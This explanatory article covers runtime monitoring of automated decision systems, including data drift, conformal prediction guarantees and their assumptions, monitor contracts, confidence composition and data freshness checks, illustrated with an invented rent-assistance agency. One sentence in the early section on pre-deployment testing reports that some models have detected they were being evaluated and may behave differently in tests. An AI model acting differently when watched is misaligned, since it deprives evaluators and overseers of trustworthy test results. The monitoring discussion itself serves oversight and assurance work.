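# Runtime monitoring of data, population assumptions and invariants in automated decision systems

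## What does a runtime monitor of a decision system check?

Runtime monitoring means checking a computer system while it is in use. An automated decision system is software that makes or largely determines decisions about people or cases, often with a model learned from past data. These decisions typically concern benefits, permits, credit or job applications. A runtime monitor for such a system is a program that observes the data going in and the decisions coming out, and reports when a condition the system depends on no longer holds.

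Official definitions disagree about how much of the decision the software has to make. The California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the state's inventory of high-risk systems covers any score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people. A program that recommends approving or denying a benefit therefore counts, even if an employee signs the decision. California's privacy regulations cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, according to the National Law Review. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers both full and partial automation. It includes simple rule-based software, but not a program that only applies a clear age limit set by regulation. The broad definition is more useful for monitoring because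 a bad recommendation causes harm when an official follows it.

In an invented example, a city agency uses a model to score 2,000 applications for rent assistance a week, based on income records that the agency loads every night. For each household, the model produces a prediction set, which is a list of the need bands (low, moderate, high) the household may belong to. The developers have derived a guarantee that the set contains the household's true band in 90% of cases. City policy allows the approval rates of two groups of applicants to differ by at most 5 percentage points. The system may not refuse a household with a statutory entitlement unless a caseworker takes part.

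These commitments fail in different ways. At 90%, about 200 of a week's 2,000 sets can miss the true band even when the system is working correctly, so one miss does not prove a fault. Refusing even one entitled household without involving a caseworker is a breach. The approval gap can only be computed over many decisions, so somebody has to choose the period.

### Why testing before deployment does not settle the matter

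The agency's developers tested the model on last year's applications. Whether the result carries over to next March depends on how closely the applicants then resemble last year's, which no test run today can establish. According to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), operating conditions can change in the meantime, data quality can deteriorate, upstream systems can fail, and relationships that a model learned can stop holding. Many such failures are silent. Ordinary software tends to crash or return an error when it breaks, but a scoring model supplied with stale incomes keeps producing well-formed scores.

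Tests cannot cover every situation that will arise, so *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring as an extension of testing into the period of use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds two reasons for monitoring that matter most for generative AI. The same input can produce different outputs, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in tests. Neither reason applies to a scoring model that always computes the same result from the same record, but a change in the people who apply can still affect such a model.

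Under the Government of Canada guide, changing the population of clients is a significant modification, like upgrading the system's analytical capabilities, and the department must then reassess the system's impact. This rule presupposes a decision to serve new clients, but a population can also drift without one. The agency will then learn of the change only by measuring the population.

### Where the checks sit

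In the example, each decision starts with a data source, the income register, which holds facts about households. The nightly load turns a household's facts into an input, the row of values the model works on. The model computes a prediction set from the input, and the agency's rules turn that set into a decision. Some weeks later, a caseworker's full assessment reveals the outcome, the band the household was really in.

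| Point on the path | In the rent-assistance example | Condition a monitor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | Income register | Last night's load arrived and is complete |
| Input | One row of values per household | Incomes and household sizes are distributed as in the reference data |
| Model output | Prediction set of need bands | The mix of predicted bands resembles that of earlier weeks |
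| Decision | Approve, refuse or refer | The approval gap is at most 5 points; no entitled household meets a refusal without a caseworker |
| Outcome | True need band, available weeks later | At least 90% of the sets contain it |

Freshness is how recent the recorded facts are when a decision uses them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists it as a dimension of data quality, alongside completeness and consistency. It needs its own check because other checks can miss stale data. Suppose the nightly load fails for two weeks. The rows in the agency's database remain complete and plausible, and because few incomes change in two weeks, their overall distribution hardly moves. But the households whose incomes did change, perhaps because someone lost a job, are the most likely to be applying for help with the rent.

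Checks on distributions compare the live population with reference data from earlier training or testing. They don't show whether a particular household's record is right. They also can't distinguish a real change in the population from a change in how the data are recorded. If the register switches from monthly to weekly incomes, every figure falls to roughly a quarter of its previous value, and the monitor will report a much poorer city. Faults of this sort are common. In 2020 Daniel Papasian and Todd Underwood, two engineers at Google, reviewed 96 breakdowns of a large machine learning pipeline and found that 60 had causes not directly related to machine learning, such as data joined incorrectly from several sources.

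An invariant is a condition that should hold on every input or decision, or over every period, while the system runs. The rule on entitled households and the 5-point limit are both invariants. A monitor can check them without reference data or waiting for outcomes, but the check depends on accurate records. If the register omits a household's entitlement, the monitor will not flag the unlawful refusal.

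Only the last row of the table directly measures whether the predictions were right, and that evidence arrives late. The rows above it provide earlier but weaker evidence. A monitor can detect a change in the model's predictions without labels (the true outcomes), but as Naveed and colleagues point out in their 2026 review, such a change does not by itself establish that the predictions have become worse. They also warn against monitoring only the model, because a problem that appears there may have started in the data, the computers that run the model, or the office that uses its output.

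### Three ways a population can change

A distribution shift, or drift, is a difference between the distribution of the live data and that of the reference data. Write X for the input and Y for the true outcome. The joint distribution of the two factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y)

Here P(Y | X) is the probability of an outcome given the input, and P(X | Y) is the probability of an input given the outcome. The standard types of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

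A simplified version of the rent example illustrates them in numbers. It has one input, whether a household has a low income, and one outcome, whether it is in high need. In the reference data, half the applicants have low incomes. Of those, 80% are in high need, compared with 20% of the other applicants.

*Covariate shift* is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, the agency sends leaflets to low-income households, and their share of applications rises from 50% to 62%, but a low-income household is just as likely to be in high need as before.

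*Label shift* is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, a charity might start referring households that it knows to be in high need, whatever their income, which raises the share of high-need applicants from 50% to 70%. As before, 80% of high-need applicants have low incomes.

*Concept shift* is a change in P(Y | X), the distribution of outcomes for a given input. For example, if rents jump across the city, the same kinds of household still apply, but an income that used to cover the rent no longer does.

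| | Low-income share of applicants | In high need, among low-income | In high need, among others | In high need, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Covariate shift (leaflets) | 62% | 80% | 20% | 57% |
| Label shift (referrals) | 62% | 90% | 37% | 70% |
| Concept shift (rents rise) | 50% | 95% | 35% | 65% |

The leaflets and the referrals produce the same inputs, so a monitor that checks only incomes records a rise from 50% to 62% in both cases and cannot distinguish them. But the relation that the model learned is still correct after the leaflets, whereas after the referrals it understates need in both income groups. When rents rise, the same monitor records no change, although the model is wrong again. Having many inputs reduces this problem but does not remove it, because how outcomes now depend on the inputs cannot be determined from the inputs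 alone.

Covariate shift can also do harm. If the model is less accurate for low-income households, a larger share of them raises its average error even though nothing about any individual household has changed. But many shifts do no damage. Naveed and colleagues note in their 2025 review that the changes found by comparing distributions may not affect a model's overall performance. A shift is called harmful if it raises the system's error, or another chosen loss, beyond a stated tolerance.

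Authors do not use these terms uniformly. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* defines feature drift as a change in P(X) and concept drift as a change in P(Y | X), without requiring the other factor to stay fixed, so the charity's referrals would count as both. The 2025 review uses "label drift" inconsistently, at one point for a shift in the model's predictions and at another for a shift in the true labels. One shift can happen without the other. For example, when rents rise, true need increases, but the model's predictions stay the same if incomes do.

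### Monitor, dashboard, alarm and fallback

A monitor is a program that observes the running system and reports whether it still meets a condition specified in advance, such as "the newest income record is less than 24 hours old". A dashboard displays measurements, such as a graph of daily approvals, and leaves viewers to judge whether anything is wrong. An alarm is a message telling particular people that a condition has failed. A fallback is a safer way to make decisions after a condition fails, such as manual review or an older model.

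The agency could have some of these without the others. Its dashboard might show the approval gap widening to 8 points over a month when nobody opened the page. A monitor with an alarm would notify the duty officer once the gap passed 5 points, but the system would keep refusing people until someone intervened. With an automatic fallback, the affected applications would go straight to caseworkers, but every false alarm would create a queue.

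The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues divides the work into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyze and respond. A monitor in the strict sense observes and detects, an alarm notifies, and a fallback is one form of response. The definition stage matters because the same measurement can lead to different conclusions under different baselines and thresholds. For example, comparing this week's incomes with last week's will miss a slow decline over two years, but comparing them with the training data will reveal it. The review found that tools largely automate observation, detection and notification, while setting up the monitor, finding the cause and responding still take a lot of human work.

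### Where the practice comes from

The oldest precursor of runtime monitoring is industrial process control. In 1924 Walter Shewhart, who worked on the quality of telephone equipment at Western Electric, devised the control chart. It plots a measured quantity over time between limits computed from the ordinary variation of the process, and a point outside the limits prompts a search for the cause. Monitors of distributions still work similarly, but they track a stream of applicants instead of a production line.

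Checks on rules draw more on runtime verification, a branch of computer science named after a 2001 workshop. Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu did early work on it at NASA's Ames Research Center, for spacecraft and aviation software. An engineer writes a rule in a formal language, and a tool turns it into a monitor that follows the program as it runs. The monitor checks only the runs it observes, whereas a proof could cover all possible runs, but it checks the actual system, so the engineer doesn't have to model it. A textbook rule is that a program may fetch the next item in a list only after checking that there is one. The agency's rule that an entitled household may be refused only after a caseworker's review has the same form.

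The third source is the operation of software services. Rao and colleagues trace it to DevOps, which combines software development with day-to-day operation and was taking shape around 2008. MLOps later extended the approach to machine learning.

By 2025 the literature was large enough that the review by Naveed and colleagues started from 9,147 search results in six databases. The review is "multivocal", meaning that it includes grey literature, such as tool documentation, white papers and company blogs, as well as formal publications. After screening the results and following up references and citations, Naveed and colleagues kept 136 works, 100 formal and 36 grey. They excluded large language models and other foundation models, as well as papers that only propose a new method for detecting drift, so the review covers monitoring systems more than the statistics inside them. Few of the works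 concern healthcare or finance. Most don't specify a field of application, and the most common field among the formal works is software-controlled machinery, such as autonomous vehicles.

The reviewers sort what these works monitor into four main groups:

- **Data:** drift in the inputs, anomalies, and quality problems such as missing or corrupted values.
- **Model behaviour:** predictive performance, concept drift, label drift and robustness.
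- **Operations and infrastructure:** response times, throughput, and the use of processors and memory.
- **Responsible machine learning:** fairness, safety, interpretability, privacy and related concerns.

Only one paper covers a fifth group, business value and user engagement. Performance and drift receive far more attention than the responsible-use concerns and have more mature methods.

The agency's needs do not fit the scheme neatly. Drift in incomes belongs under data, and the 90% guarantee belongs under model behaviour. The 5-point limit is a fairness measure that the review calls outcome parity, which requires no true labels. The review's closest match to the rule on entitled households is a safety rule for machines, such as braking when an object comes too close. The review barely mentions the age of the data, on which the nightly load depends. Its tables list this under operations,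 where one study tracked the age of the data tables that supply a model's inputs.

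## How does a formal guarantee depend on the world, and can its assumptions be monitored?

The rent-assistance agency's 90% guarantee comes from a mathematical argument about last year's cases. It covers a household that applies next March only if something connects last year's cases with next March's. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) describes that connection for cyber-physical systems, which are software-controlled machines such as cars and drones. The same logic applies to decisions about people.

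They distinguish an abstract guarantee from an operational one. Someone establishes an abstract guarantee for a model and the data behind it, for example by proving a theorem. An operational guarantee is a claim about the real system under the conditions it actually meets. An assumption leads from one to the other:

Ĝ(m, x) ∧ A(w, e, m, x) ⇒ G(w, e)

In the agency's case, m is a mathematical description of applicants as random draws, and x is last year's assessed cases. The real system w is the scoring program on the agency's computers, and its environment e consists of this month's applicants, their rents and the state of the income register. The developers can prove the abstract guarantee Ĝ because it involves only m and x. They cannot prove the assumption A, that this month's applicants follow the same distribution as last year's, because it also involves the real world. If A is true,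 the operational guarantee G follows.

An assumption in this sense must be satisfiable and falsifiable. "The environment behaves reasonably" does not qualify because no observation could contradict it, so a monitor would have nothing to check.

### What engineers state and what they leave out

Li and colleagues collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and labelled them by hand. Of the assumption labels, 53.8% concerned how the mathematical model simplifies the system and whether the model is accurate. Only 8.5% concerned sensors and perception. Safety was the most common guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee labels.

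That imbalance is a problem because a controller proven safe can still crash into an obstacle its camera missed. Papers that guaranteed safety seldom stated how reliable perception had to be, or what they assumed about neural networks, even when a network handled the perception or steering. Many safety guarantees held only from certain starting states, and many papers replaced uncertainty with fixed bounds, which don't show how likely a failure is. Li and colleagues cite as a good example a safety proof by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay. It assumes that at most *k* of any *m* consecutive measurements are missing, which a program can check by counting the missing measurements.

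The survey describes what researchers write down, which may differ from what engineers check. Page limits could explain some of the omissions, and the survey excluded research on how people interact with such machines. The gap in sensing assumptions still matters to the agency, because its income register serves as a sensor and a proof about the scoring model can easily leave the register out.

### Three guarantees and their assumptions

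**Coverage of prediction sets.** The agency builds its prediction sets with conformal prediction, a method developed by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer that works with almost any model. In the common "split" version, the developers set aside *n* assessed cases not used for training. They give each case a score, which is high when the true need band fits the model's prediction badly. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold, where α is the tolerated rate of misses. With 999 cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. A new household's prediction set contains every band whose score is at or below the threshold.

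*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the short proof. If the new case is exchangeable with the 999 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It takes one of the lowest 900 places with a probability of 90%, and in exactly those cases the set contains the true band. Hence

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

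where X is the new household's data, Y its true band and C(X) its prediction set.

Cases are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable. Formally, (Z₁, …, Zₙ) has the same joint distribution as (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n)) for every permutation σ. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) notes that exchangeability is a weaker condition. For example, files drawn at random from a cabinet without replacement are exchangeable, even though each draw changes which files remain. Applications that arrive while rents are climbing violate exchangeability because the later ones differ systematically from the earlier ones.

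The theorem does not require a good model, since a poor one produces larger sets. But according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the coverage is only marginal, meaning that it holds on average over the calibration data and the new case. The agency could reach 90% overall with 95% coverage for four-fifths of its applicants and 70% for the remaining fifth.

Without exchangeability, coverage can fall far below its target. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models for chronic kidney disease against a 90% coverage target. On test cases from the original dataset, four models met the target and the other reached 80%. On a second group of patients, from a demonstration sample of hospital records, all five fell to between 21% and 25%. The second group was a deliberate stress test, and smaller departures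 from exchangeability reduce coverage less. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Barber and colleagues that conformal validity can tolerate bounded departures.

**Bounds from a held-out sample.** Suppose the agency's model also picks a single most likely band, and picks wrongly in 8% of 2,000 held-out cases. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far luck could have flattered that figure. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

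true error ≤ observed error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For δ = 0.05 the added margin is 2.7 percentage points, so the bound is 10.7%. Li and colleagues recommend stating such guarantees in two layers, one for the chance that a new case comes out wrong and one for the chance that the sample was misleadingly favourable. Here, the agency can be 95% confident that a new case will come out right with a probability of at least 89.3%.

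The same method bounds the gap between two groups' approval rates. If the gap is 2 points among 1,000 held-out applicants from each group, the 95% margin is about 6 points, so the true gap could be as large as 8 points, above the agency's 5-point limit. With 10,000 from each group, the margin shrinks to about 2 points, and the upper bound of about 4 points is within the limit.

Both bounds assume that the held-out cases are independent draws from the population the system will serve, and that nobody used those cases to build or choose the model. If the developers tried fifty models on the sample and kept the best, the 8% is too optimistic, and live data on applicants' incomes cannot show that this happened.

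**A safety proof about a moving robot.** Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, studied a delivery robot that shares its lane with a moving obstacle. They used a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a model, to verify that the robot always stands still by the time the obstacle reaches it. The robot has to brake, or change lanes, when the distance to the obstacle falls to

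d = v_robot · t + v_max · t + b

where t is the robot's braking time, v_max is the greatest speed it assumes for the obstacle, and b is a safety buffer.

In simulations without lane changes, the robot always assumed that obstacles moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second. A monitor compared the obstacle's observed speed with that limit and made the robot brake when the obstacle exceeded it. Some obstacles moved so fast that the robot still hit them. The robot also hit obstacles that stayed within the limit if it reacted only to objects very close to it. With a well-chosen reaction distance, however, it avoided collisions in some conditions that the proof did not cover.

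The assumptions behind the three kinds of guarantee differ in what a monitor can observe:

| Guarantee | Assumption | Can a monitor observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal coverage; held-out error bound | Live inputs have the same distribution as the earlier ones | At once, from a large enough sample of inputs |
| Conformal coverage; held-out error bound | Outcomes depend on inputs as before | Only with labels |
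| Conformal coverage | The next case will be exchangeable with past ones | Not at all in advance |
| Held-out error or fairness bound | Developers did not use the sample to choose the model | Not from live data, only from development records |
| Held-out fairness bound | Each group's applicants lead to approvals at the same rate as before | At once, from decisions |
| Robot safety proof | The obstacle moves at 0.2 m/s or less | At once, within sensor range |
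| Robot safety proof | The obstacle will stay below that speed until the robot stops | Not at all in advance |
| Robot safety proof | The sensor measures speed correctly | Not with that sensor alone |

"Observe" here means "be able to detect a violation". Statistical tests, including the test martingales used for continuous monitoring, can produce strong evidence against exchangeability but cannot prove that it holds. The approval gap is a special case because a fairness monitor can measure it directly on live decisions, which checks the guarantee's conclusion as well as its assumption.

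### Contracts that include an alarm

Software engineers often write such conditions as an assume-guarantee contract, A ⇒ G: if the component's surroundings satisfy A, its behaviour will satisfy G. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, propose proving this implication before deployment and monitoring A afterwards. The contract then becomes

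(A ⇒ G) ∧ (¬A ⇒ Alarm)

Ideally, either the guarantee holds or somebody receives an alarm. This requires a monitor that catches every violation, and the paper's own example shows how a violation can go undetected.

The example is a small program that adds up the distance travelled along a series of GPS points. Each line of input should hold a time, a latitude and a longitude. The monitor checks, for example, that latitudes are between −90 and 90 and that times never run backwards. It sits inside the program, so it receives only the numbers that the input routines pass on. Sokolsky and colleagues checked that it never raises an alarm on correctly formatted input, but they could not show that it always raises one on faulty input.

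They compared two versions of the program. The first reads number by number and ignores line breaks, so deleting them has no effect. If a new sensor adds altitude to every line, this version reads altitudes as times and times as latitudes, and the monitor will probably raise many alarms. The second version reads line by line and skips the added altitude. But if the line breaks disappear, it treats the whole journey as one line, reads the first point and discards the rest. The resulting distance is wrong, but the monitor raises no alarm because every value it receives is plausible. Stating the number of points at the end of the input would expose the loss.

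Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, say that contracts for learned components should also cover sensor quality, response times and the operating conditions in which a prediction should be reliable. They want a component to report "unknown" when those conditions fail, so that later steps don't treat a guess as a fact. They also point out that engineers can prove some properties that no monitor can check, because the check depends on a hidden physical state, on future behaviour or on a computation that takes too long. Engineers often set alarm thresholds by testing, and Zheng and colleagues stress that this provides empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee.

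### Combining uncertain monitors

A monitor can often give only a probability that an assumption holds. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) shows how to combine several such probabilities into one confidence that the system will be safe.

The engineers first verify the system under explicit assumptions and write down, as a logical formula, which combination of them is sufficient for safety. If the proof requires both A₁ and A₂, the formula is A₁ ∧ A₂. If either of two redundant sensors is enough, it is A₁ ∨ A₂.

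The engineers then build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it. A monitor is calibrated if its outputs match how often the assumption holds, so that when it outputs 0.8, for example, the assumption holds 80% of the time. Raw monitors are rarely calibrated, so the engineers adjust the outputs with Platt scaling, which fits a curve to past outputs and records of whether the assumption held. They can penalise overconfidence more heavily than excessive caution, because a missed violation is worse than a false alarm.

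Finally, a composition function combines the calibrated reports according to the formula. Suppose the agency's monitors give a probability of 0.9 that the income records are current and 0.8 that the applicants resemble last year's, and the guarantee needs both assumptions to hold. If the two assumptions are independent, the probability that both hold is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Without independence, it can be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.80. It is lowest if the assumptions never fail together, because the 10% and 20% failure rates then add up, and highest if the records are out of date only when the applicants have changed too.

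Ruchkin and colleagues compare several functions:

- **Product:** multiplies the reports, giving 0.72 here.
- **Squared product:** a more cautious variant for two monitors, giving 0.52.
- **Weighted average:** gives more weight to the less variable monitor. Equal weights would give 0.85, which is more than the highest possible probability, 0.80.
- **Logistic regression and a Bayesian update:** learn the combination from data in which both monitors ran together.

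They consider it cautious to assume independence unless the assumptions share a cause of failure. That warning applies to redundant safeguards, where either of two assumptions is enough for the guarantee to hold. Independence then gives a probability of 0.98, but a shared cause can lower the true figure to 0.90. When the guarantee needs both assumptions, a shared cause raises the true probability above the 0.72 that independence gives.

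The framework also has to link assumptions to safety itself, and this takes two further quantities. Let e₁ be the highest chance that a real run is safe although the model could not have produced it. Let e₂ be the highest chance that a run is safe although it lies outside the assumptions, among the runs the model can produce. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that

P(safe | assumptions violated) ≤ e₁ + e₂

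The sum e₁ + e₂ is an upper limit on how likely the system is to be safe when its assumptions are violated. If the sum is small, the system seldom stays safe after a violation, so an alarm about the assumptions is a good predictor of danger. If the composed monitor's average calibration error with respect to the assumptions is e₃, its error with respect to safety is at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃. Engineers need neither e₁ nor e₂ to limit overconfidence alone, because the assumptions are sufficient for safety and the system is therefore at least as likely to be safe as the assumptions are to hold.

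Ruchkin and colleagues tested the framework on two simulated systems with neural network controllers. The first, run 2,002 times, was an underpowered car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill within 110 time steps. The second, run 194 times, was an underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. In about a third of the vehicle's runs, a fin could jam. Each system had one monitor for its state (where it started or where it was) and another for its dynamics (whether it moved as the model predicted).

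The table gives two measures of how well the monitors predicted safety. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen safe moment gets a higher confidence than an unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A lower calibration error is better.

| | State monitor | Dynamics monitor | Product | Bayesian update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, discrimination | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
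| Car, calibration error | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Underwater vehicle, discrimination | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Underwater vehicle, calibration error | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

Multiplying the monitors' reported confidences clearly helped with the car, but for the underwater vehicle it barely improved on the state monitor alone. Penalizing overconfidence more heavily made the underwater vehicle's product cautious at every confidence level but hardly changed the car's, whose worst errors were among values above 90%. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore suggest using such a combined confidence as an early warning rather than as the final judgment on safety.

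When the assumptions failed, the car still reached the top in 18% of cases and the underwater vehicle stayed within range in 6%. An alarm about the assumptions was therefore strong evidence of trouble in both systems. The agency cannot assume the same of its own alarms, because many population shifts do no damage. It would also struggle to calibrate its monitors, because it may have documented only a handful of real shifts, whereas a simulator can produce thousands of runs in which an assumption is known to hold or fail.

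### What an alarm shows, and what silence shows

The simplified rent example, with one input (low income or not) and one outcome (high need or not), shows how far an assumption and its guarantee can come apart. Suppose calibration has produced sets that list both outcomes for a low-income household and only "not high" for any other. In the reference data these sets cover every low-income household and 80% of the others, which makes 90% overall. A monitor that watches only incomes then meets the three shifts from the earlier table:

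| | Exchangeable with the reference data? | Income monitor | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | Yes | Silent | 90% |
| Covariate shift (leaflets) | No | Alarm | 92.4% |
| Label shift (referrals) | No | Alarm | 86% |
| Concept shift (rents rise) | No | Silent | 82.5% |

After the leaflets, the assumption is false, so the proof no longer supports the 90% figure, but coverage has gone up and the figure happens to be true. Gopinath (2026) argues in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* that a proof of an implication remains a proof when the world changes, so a lost guarantee need not mean that the proof was wrong. It also need not mean that the system has failed, because "A implies G" and "not A" together imply nothing about G. An alarm gives the agency a reason to measure coverage by other means, and perhaps to be more careful until it has done so.

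The rise in rents is the more dangerous case, because coverage is at its lowest while the monitor raises no alarm. The absence of an alarm is more reassuring when the monitor catches more violations. Suppose an assumption fails in one week out of ten, and the monitor raises a false alarm in 5% of good weeks. If it catches 80% of violations, the chance that the assumption failed during a week without an alarm is 2.3%. If it catches only 20%, the chance is 8.6%, close to the 10% the agency would have guessed without a monitor.

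Gopinath therefore wants monitors to distinguish three states: established, violated and unknown. Missing, stale or ambiguous evidence belongs under "unknown". A dashboard that shows green whenever no violation has been reported treats "unknown" as "established", so it will stay green even when a data feed breaks.

Timing causes a similar error. Income records that pass a check at 2 a.m. may be out of date when the model scores an application at 3 p.m. Gopinath's remedies include a safety margin, a limit on how fast the condition can change, and checking and acting in a single step. The agency can easily do the last by testing a record's age when it makes a decision. The robot has to rely on margins because it cannot stop instantly.

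Gopinath adds that a fallback's guarantee must not depend on the assumption whose failure triggered the fallback. An older model calibrated on the same applicants as the current one is a poor fallback when the applicants change. Manual review does not depend on that calibration, but it may still use the same faulty register.

Monitors also depend on assumptions. *The Premise Is the Problem* examines models that keep adapting while in use and monitor themselves with statistics that require exchangeable scores. When successive forecasts cover overlapping periods, their errors share some of the same observations, so the scores are correlated. The exchangeability assumption then fails, even if the forecasts are as good as they can be.

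### Runtime monitors in assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence, such as a proof or a test result. Engineers have traditionally completed it before deployment. Several recent projects attach monitors to individual claims, so that evidence collected during operation can weaken a claim or reopen it for review.

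*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes two runtime monitors, using the example of a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. An assumption monitor would check for violations of the engineers' assumptions about sensors or control. A confidence monitor would track a claim's confidence score. If an assumption failed or the score fell below a minimum such as 0.95, the claim would be reopened and tagged with a rough estimate of the work needed to produce new evidence. This would spare engineers from reviewing the whole argument after every incident. So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have implemented only the design stage, in which software rewrites parts of the argument when verification results change, and the runtime stage remains a proposal.

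For each claim linked to a monitor, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event. For example, the agency might assume that income records are less than 24 hours old and check the newest record every hour. If that record is older, the agency would send new applications to caseworkers within the hour, and the duty officer would decide when automated scoring resumes.

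When a monitor is used as evidence, the argument also depends on the monitor working correctly. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) addresses this for Copilot, a language for writing monitors for safety-critical systems such as aircraft. Its CopilotVerifier tool checks that each program the Copilot compiler produces behaves as the monitor's specification requires, rather than proving the compiler correct in general. This catches compilation errors, but it does not detect a badly chosen condition in the specification.

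Most monitors report only whether a constraint is violated, according to *CUBICS* (2026), and give no measure of confidence in how likely a failure is. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, supply such a measure for software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before deployment, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.7%. Their method divides the weight of evidence for a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty:

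belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Here r counts the observations that support the claim and s counts those that contradict it. At runtime, the monitor processes video in windows of ten frames. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones present. Ten frames without a violation give a belief of 0.83, a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.17. With three violations in the window, belief falls to 0.58 and disbelief rises to 0.25.

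Adding those ten frames to the test results would hide the problem, since belief in the detector would fall only from 95.6% to 95.5%. Herd and colleagues therefore add a penalty that shifts weight from belief to disbelief as soon as a violation occurs. In their simulations, confidence dropped at once and recovered slowly. They put prompt warning ahead of statistical exactness, so the resulting number is not an ordinary probability estimate. They also suggest increasing uncertainty when no new evidence arrives, so that an old success does not count forever.

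The monitor could count missed cones only because the simulator supplied the position of every cone. On a real road, it would need those positions from another source, just as the agency must wait for its caseworkers' assessments to learn which prediction sets were wrong.

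## How is it checked that incoming data are fresh, complete and correct?

On a Monday at 02:00, a job copies the income register into the rent-assistance agency's database. The newest records in the copy are from Friday at 18:00, when the register's office closed. When a caseworker opens the first application of the week at 09:00, the copy was made 7 hours ago, but its newest records are 63 hours old. A status light that turns green whenever the job succeeds doesn't show the age of the records, and would be green even if the job had copied last month's file again.

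Freshness therefore has to count from the recorded event:

age of a fact = time of the decision − time of the event it records

The time of loading gives only a minimum for this age, because no job can load an event before it happens.

### Limits for each source

Using the same age limit for all sources works badly. If the register records nothing at weekends, a 24-hour limit raises an alarm every Monday, and staff soon learn to ignore it. It is better to require that the register's newest record date from the last working day. A monthly update may be enough for household size, which changes slowly, but not for employment, because losing a job can change what a household needs within the week.

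The newest record can't show whether a source has nothing new to report or has stopped working. To distinguish the two, the register has to confirm regularly that its data are complete up to a stated time, even when nothing has happened. Some rows in a table can also be old even when the table as a whole is fresh. If one employer stopped reporting in March, its workers' incomes date from March, even if every other employer reported yesterday. The agency therefore needs to check the source after each load and the household's own record when it makes a decision.

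Data can also arrive late or incomplete. Suppose forty district offices send records to the register, and the smallest supplies 1% of them. If its file is missing, the total row count falls by 1%, which is within ordinary daily variation, but the count for that district falls to zero. *The ML Test Score*, a checklist by Breck, Cai and colleagues drawn from machine learning practice at Google, warns that a model's overall accuracy can rise by 1% while its accuracy for one country drops by 50%. This often happens because the pipeline lost an important part of the training data or received it late.

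If a file that was missing on Monday arrives on Tuesday, it changes the database used for Monday's decisions. The agency should keep the version of the data used for each decision. Otherwise, auditors will later judge caseworkers by facts the caseworkers didn't have.

### When the model is out of date

A model can also become stale, which Breck and colleagues define as the pipeline having failed to train and install a sufficiently recent one. They suggest measuring the effect of staleness with a small live experiment that sends some traffic to older models. Comparing models of several ages gives a curve of quality against age, and the team running the system sets its alarm at the age where the loss of quality becomes unacceptable.

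To measure how errors increase with a model's age, the agency can run its old models on recently assessed cases, since it can hardly give randomly chosen applicants decisions from an outdated model. Suppose a one-month-old model picks the wrong need band in 8% of these cases, a six-month-old model in 9% and a one-year-old model in 13%. If the agency tolerates an increase of 2 percentage points, the age limit for a model is somewhere between six months and a year. These error rates reflect how fast the world changed in the past, so a sudden jump in rents could make even a month-old model useless.

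Breck and colleagues also recommend measuring the model's age at each stage of the training pipeline, to show where an update has stalled. Rarely updated models are also at risk because the one engineer who knows how to retrain them may leave.

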